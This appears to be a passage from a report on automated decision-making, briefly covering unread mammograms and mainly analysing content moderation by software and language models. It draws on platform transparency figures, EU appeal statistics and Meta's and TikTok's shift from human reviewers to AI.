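| Nobody reads the mammogram | Radiologists who cannot see the model's result find very few cancers among the cases it would clear, and few of those are aggressive |

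Screening for diabetic eye disease is a precedent for the last step. Before American regulators allowed a model to screen for the disease without a specialist, the model's maker tested it without one on 900 people with diabetes. The model had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to Sánchez. But many people with diabetes have no regular eye examinations, so the model gives them an additional check, whereas Vara's certificate allows a programme to remove two existing checks.

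A randomised trial of unread mammograms would be valuable, but one the size of MASAI could not detect a loss of 130 cancers per million women. Even if all of those cancers appeared before the next screening, they would raise the Swedish interval cancer rate by only about 7%, whereas a trial of that size might rule out an increase of 20%. To measure such a small loss, programmes would have to combine studies like Elías-Cabot's with cancer registers covering millions of women. They would then have to decide whether the radiologists' time could prevent more harm elsewhere.

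## Comment and content moderation in routine use

Few trials like those in breast screening have been run on online moderation. Most of the evidence comes from platforms' own figures, disclosures required by EU law, staff accounts, and a natural experiment in 2020. Much of it is produced by companies with a financial interest.

### A newspaper's comment queue

In 2017, the *New York Times* began sorting readers' comments with Moderator, software it had developed with Jigsaw. Until then, 14 moderators had read about 11,000 comments a day, or almost 800 each, which allowed about 37 seconds per comment in an eight-hour day. The paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments.

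The software learned from the moderators' past decisions and gave each comment a summary score for how likely it was to be obscene, toxic or rejected. Moderators saw the comments grouped by score and could approve a whole group at once. The newspaper also planned to publish some comments without human review, if moderators were almost certain to approve them.

This plan let the model act alone only to publish comments. If the model lets an insult through, any reader can report it, but if it removes a harmless comment, usually only the author will notice. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used language models similarly. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, the models take posts off the review queue when the company is sure there is no violation, so moderators can spend their time on the rest.

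The largest platforms also automate removals. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The other 5.9%, about 6 million items, did have human review.

These percentages exclude decisions to leave content up. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads. The remaining 35 billion or so were far too many for people to watch, so software must have made nearly all of those decisions too.

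### YouTube in the spring of 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent most of its reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software remove many videos that a person would normally have checked first. It expected more wrong removals as a result, so it generally did not count removals made without human review towards a ban on the uploader's account. YouTube's transparency reports give approximate figures for before and after the change.

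| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

YouTube's removals nearly doubled, and so did the success rate of appeals. In September, the company told the *Financial Times* that it was bringing back human reviewers, and removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter.

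This is the closest thing moderation has to a natural experiment, but YouTube effectively lowered its threshold for removal at the same time as it reduced human review. It deliberately accepted more wrong removals to avoid leaving harmful videos up, especially in areas such as child safety. We therefore can't separate the effect of less human review from the effect of the lower threshold. People stuck at home may also have uploaded different videos, and the models were much weaker than today's.

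Losing reviewers can also reduce enforcement. Facebook relied heavily on people to judge posts about suicide and self-harm, and the number of such posts it acted on fell by almost half in the same quarter.

### Complaints and reversals in the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a Danish government centre, compares eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The table shows users' complaints about moderation decisions in the EU.

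| Platform | Complaints per month | Complaints per million users | Reversed, fully or partly | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 24,630 | 446 | 69% | 7 hours |
| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 14,093 | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 4,895 | 40% | 12 minutes |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 4,122 | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| Pinterest | 55,237 | 653 | 28% | 7.3 hours |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 139 | 27% | 4 hours |
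| Snapchat | 21,321 | 219 | 12% | 11 hours |
| X | 105,156 | 1,624 | 6% | 104 hours |

Over two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take disputes to independent settlement bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

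Three out of four complaints to X never reached a decision, so the table doesn't show that X makes the fewest mistakes. X reversed roughly a quarter of the complaints it did decide, about the same share as YouTube. It is also unclear from the reports whether people or software decided the complaints. The median decision time of 12 minutes on Instagram suggests heavy use of software, although the law requires qualified staff to supervise these decisions.

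### Why the figures don't compare

Platforms published the first transparency reports on a common EU template in early 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), it is now easy to compare how many decisions platforms make in areas such as scams. But the Danish comparison found that platforms still fill in the template differently.

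Platforms count different actions as moderation decisions. YouTube made about 10,000 decisions per million users per month on its own initiative, and 89% of them removed something. TikTok made about 293,000, but more than half only limited who would see the content. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X mostly suspended accounts. Platforms also put many decisions in a category called "other", including 70% of Facebook's and 91% of Snapchat's.

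A platform's figures may not be comparable even with its own earlier ones. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million EU removals for the first half of 2025. The total for the second half was 112 million, but Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that this included comments for the first time. Snapchat's monthly reports of illegal content fell from 760,000 to about 1,000 after it began counting only those that users sent through a special form.

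The share of decisions made by software also depends on the stage of the workflow. Software made most of TikTok's removals, but Facebook and Instagram recorded no automated decisions on users' reports of illegal content. YouTube used software for 57% of such reports. Many of them concerned copyright, and a program can often match a copied video to the original.

Stated error rates are also hard to compare. TikTok reports that it confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 as correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Unlike TikTok's figure, Meta's figures include decisions by people as well as automated ones. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company's staff label a sample of the content it has acted on. Another company's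 staff might label the same posts differently.

Meta also publishes a much more flattering figure in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which puts wrong removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. These 53 million mistakes are a tiny share of hundreds of billions of posts, but precision was about 90% at the time, so they were also about a tenth of everything Meta acted on. Anyone deciding whether to trust a removal needs the second figure.

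Precision doesn't count violations that Meta missed, so a platform can raise it by acting only on the most obvious cases. Meta narrowed its automated enforcement in 2025, and Social Media Today points out that this reduced wrong removals but left more harmful content up.

### Mistakes that nobody appeals

In the spring of 2020, users appealed only about 3% of YouTube's video removals. YouTube reinstated 160,000 videos after appeal, or 1.4% of all removals. That would be the error rate if every other removal was correct. If the other removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the error rate would be 49%, or 5.6 million videos. The true rate was probably between these figures, because users whose videos were wrongly removed are more likely to appeal, but many of them never do.

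TikTok's recent figures raise the same problem. In the second half of 2025, it took about 52 million actions a month in the EU on its own initiative. Users contested 2.5 million decisions a month, and TikTok reversed 46% of them, or almost 1.2 million. The reversals equal about 2.2% of its actions, close to the 2.4% of automated decisions that TikTok counts as wrong. If the true error rate was 2.4%, users must have successfully appealed nearly every mistake, even though they contested only about one action in 20. More likely, TikTok's error rate mostly reflects the mistakes that appeals revealed, and the true rate is higher. However, the two figures don't cover exactly the same decisions, so the match could be a coincidence.

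A platform that makes appeals difficult will also receive fewer of them, which makes its moderation look better. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

A reversal doesn't always prove that the original decision was wrong. The person or program deciding the appeal can make a mistake, and Meta also restores posts when circumstances change, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Still, mistakes that nobody appeals are probably much more common than mistaken reversals.

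Appeals against removals don't cover abuse that stayed up, which is reviewed on appeal only if someone reports the post and then contests the platform's decision to leave it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent settlement body, reviewed platforms' decisions to leave up reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them. The article *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* gives rates from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. Only determined users take a case this far, so we can't apply these percentages to all reported posts, but they do show that the platforms' own review leaves many mistakes uncorrected.

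### Meta's plan to replace most human review

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would shift much of its content enforcement to more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that supply Meta's moderators.

Language models had already replaced people for about half of all review requests at Meta, according to a *Financial Times* report from June summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise this share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026) covers the same plan in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, but the 90% refers to review tasks, not to staff as the title suggests.

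Meta argues that the new systems enforce its rules better than human reviewers do, making 13% fewer mistakes and finding 10% more violations. Suppose that human reviewers remove 10,000 posts, 9,000 of them correctly. If "mistakes" means wrong removals, the language models would do as follows.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrong removals | 1,000 | 870 |
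| Share of removals that are correct | 90% | 92% |

Changing the threshold alone could not produce this result, because both kinds of error fall. If Meta tested people and models on the same posts, the models are more accurate by its standard. The improvement is useful but modest, and 870 people would still lose a post that broke no rule.

Some of the other results Meta reports are more impressive. The company says that one system caught twice as many posts soliciting sex as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and that another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Software can also detect a hijacked account from a combination of a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which looks harmless to a reviewer. In such cases, the model has information that the reviewer lacks, which is the reverse of the usual argument for human review.

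Several employees gave the *Guardian* a very different account of the change in November, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said that the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly remove posts. Some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, and one employee tried to contact teams and found that they no longer existed. Users with a complicated case find it harder to reach anyone who can help.

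Both accounts could be accurate. Meta describes an average over many posts, most of them easy, while employees are more likely to hear about cases that went badly wrong. Workers who fear for their jobs have a reason to criticise the replacement, and Meta has a reason to praise it because it reportedly expects to save billions a year. But a lower average error rate doesn't resolve the employees' complaint about appeals, because a model that makes 13% fewer mistakes can still leave users worse off if nobody is available to correct the ones it makes.

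A faulty software update can affect every user within minutes, whereas a tired moderator affects only her own queue. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its wrong removals for a very brief period in late 2025. However, software is quicker to fix, provided somebody notices the fault.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only after it has consistently done better than the existing system. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and inform law enforcement where the law requires it. These safeguards protect users from some of the most damaging mistakes, but they don't guarantee a human decision for someone who has lost a single post.

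Meta's measurements will become harder to interpret as this change continues. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, by labelling samples. In the last quarter of 2025, nudity on Instagram appeared to rise because Meta had changed how it trained the people who label the samples. In March 2026, Meta said that it would also use AI for this measurement, starting with its next reports. In the next report, Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from about 0.1% to between 0.07% and 0.08%. Some of that fall may come from the new way of measuring. If Meta uses similar models to enforce its rules and to estimate violations, both may miss the same posts.

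### Languages and groups

Moderation can improve on average while getting worse for some users. Suppose that people make mistakes equally often in every language, and that the models make 30% fewer mistakes than people on four-fifths of posts but 55% more on the rest. The total number of mistakes would still fall by 13%.

Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Meta hired, examined how Meta moderated content about the conflict between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content, relative to the number of users, and left up more violating content in Hebrew, partly because Meta had a model for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. An overall error rate would not have shown that the errors ran in opposite directions for the two languages.

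The number of human moderators also varies widely by language. In the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram shared 2,961 moderators who spoke Spanish, three who spoke Estonian, two who spoke Latvian and one who spoke Maltese. X had moderators for only nine of the EU's 24 official languages. TikTok cut its Danish-speaking moderators from 27 in 2023 to 11, according to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026). These counts overstate the staff available in some languages, because some platforms count a moderator once for each language they speak.

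Language coverage is one of the best arguments for language models. Meta says that its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. For a Maltese speaker, the realistic alternative to a model may be a single overworked moderator or someone reading a machine translation.

But a model that covers a language can still judge posts in it poorly. The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, and Meta has few such decisions in languages with few moderators. Having few moderators also makes it hard to check the models' results. To measure precision, Meta may have two people label a post and a third settle any disagreement, but it can't do this in Maltese, for which it has one moderator.

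Mistakes can do more harm in countries where Meta has invested less in moderation. APC, an association of digital-rights groups, warns in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that weaker safety teams could allow online abuse to turn into offline persecution, as it has after earlier failures. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026, including some on those teams. The warning is a reason to test the models there first, but not evidence that they do worse than the understaffed teams they replace.

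### TikTok's cuts and what moderators see

TikTok's report for the first half of 2026 lists 3,738 moderators for the EU, 41% fewer than the 6,354 it had in October 2024. That is 64 more than in the previous report, so the cuts there have stopped for now. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok also announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London.

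Automated systems made 87% of TikTok's video removals worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, they made more than 97%, according to figures Elton quotes. The increase could reflect a rapid shift to automation, a change in what counts as an automated removal, or both. TikTok reinstated 8.4 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, equal to almost 5% of those it removed.

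Elton also interviewed Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years. She describes viewing pornography, terrorism, rapes, self-harm, animal abuse and the sexual exploitation of children. Sparing moderators this exposure is the strongest argument for automation apart from accuracy and cost. Even if a person judges such videos slightly better than a model does, the gain may not justify the harm to the person watching them.

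In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and its contractor Sama. People who join a lawsuit are more likely to have been harmed, so these diagnoses can't show how common the disorder is among all moderators.

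Meta lists repetitive review of graphic content among the tasks better suited to AI than to people. Much of this material is horrifying but easy to classify, so a model could remove it with few mistakes and no person would have to watch it. A platform that sends reviewers only the cases its model is uncertain about would already spare them many of these videos. Reviewers would still judge the difficult cases, such as whether a video of a killing is propaganda or evidence of a war crime.

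Whether individual moderators are better off depends on what the company does with its savings. If a model removes half of the disturbing videos from the queue and the company lays off half of the moderators, each remaining moderator still watches as many as before. To reduce the harm to moderators, the company has to cut staff more slowly than it cuts the work, or give them shorter shifts and better psychological care. Some people will still have to view the worst material to label examples and check the model's decisions.

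### An independent test of Meta's claim

A fair test would give the same posts to the language models and to human reviewers working under normal conditions. A separate panel would then judge each post without knowing what either had decided. The panel should include several native speakers for each language and record how often they disagree, because on contested posts a decision counted as a mistake may only reflect a minority opinion.

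The researchers would need posts that Meta had left up as well as posts it had removed. Violations are so rare that a random sample would contain few of them. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about ten in 10,000 randomly sampled views would be of violating content. The researchers could instead take extra posts that one of the systems flagged as suspicious, add a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to match the whole platform.

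They should report wrong removals and missed violations separately for each language, type of rule and group of users. Each of these results needs a large sample. If people are wrong about 10% of their removals, cutting those errors by 13% would lower the rate to 8.7%. Confirming that difference with separate samples would take about 8,000 removals per workflow in each language. Judging the same posts under both workflows could reduce this number.

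A test on stored posts would still leave out appeals and users' reactions. To include these, Meta could randomly assign accounts to one of three workflows: people decide, models decide, or models decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. The researchers would measure how many people saw violating posts before Meta removed them, how many innocent users lost a post or an account, and how long it took them to get it back. They would also have to repeat the test, since spammers and abusers will look for weaknesses in whichever system Meta uses.

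Outsiders can't run such a test without Meta's cooperation. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data. Public data would not be enough anyway, because it doesn't include posts a platform has already removed.
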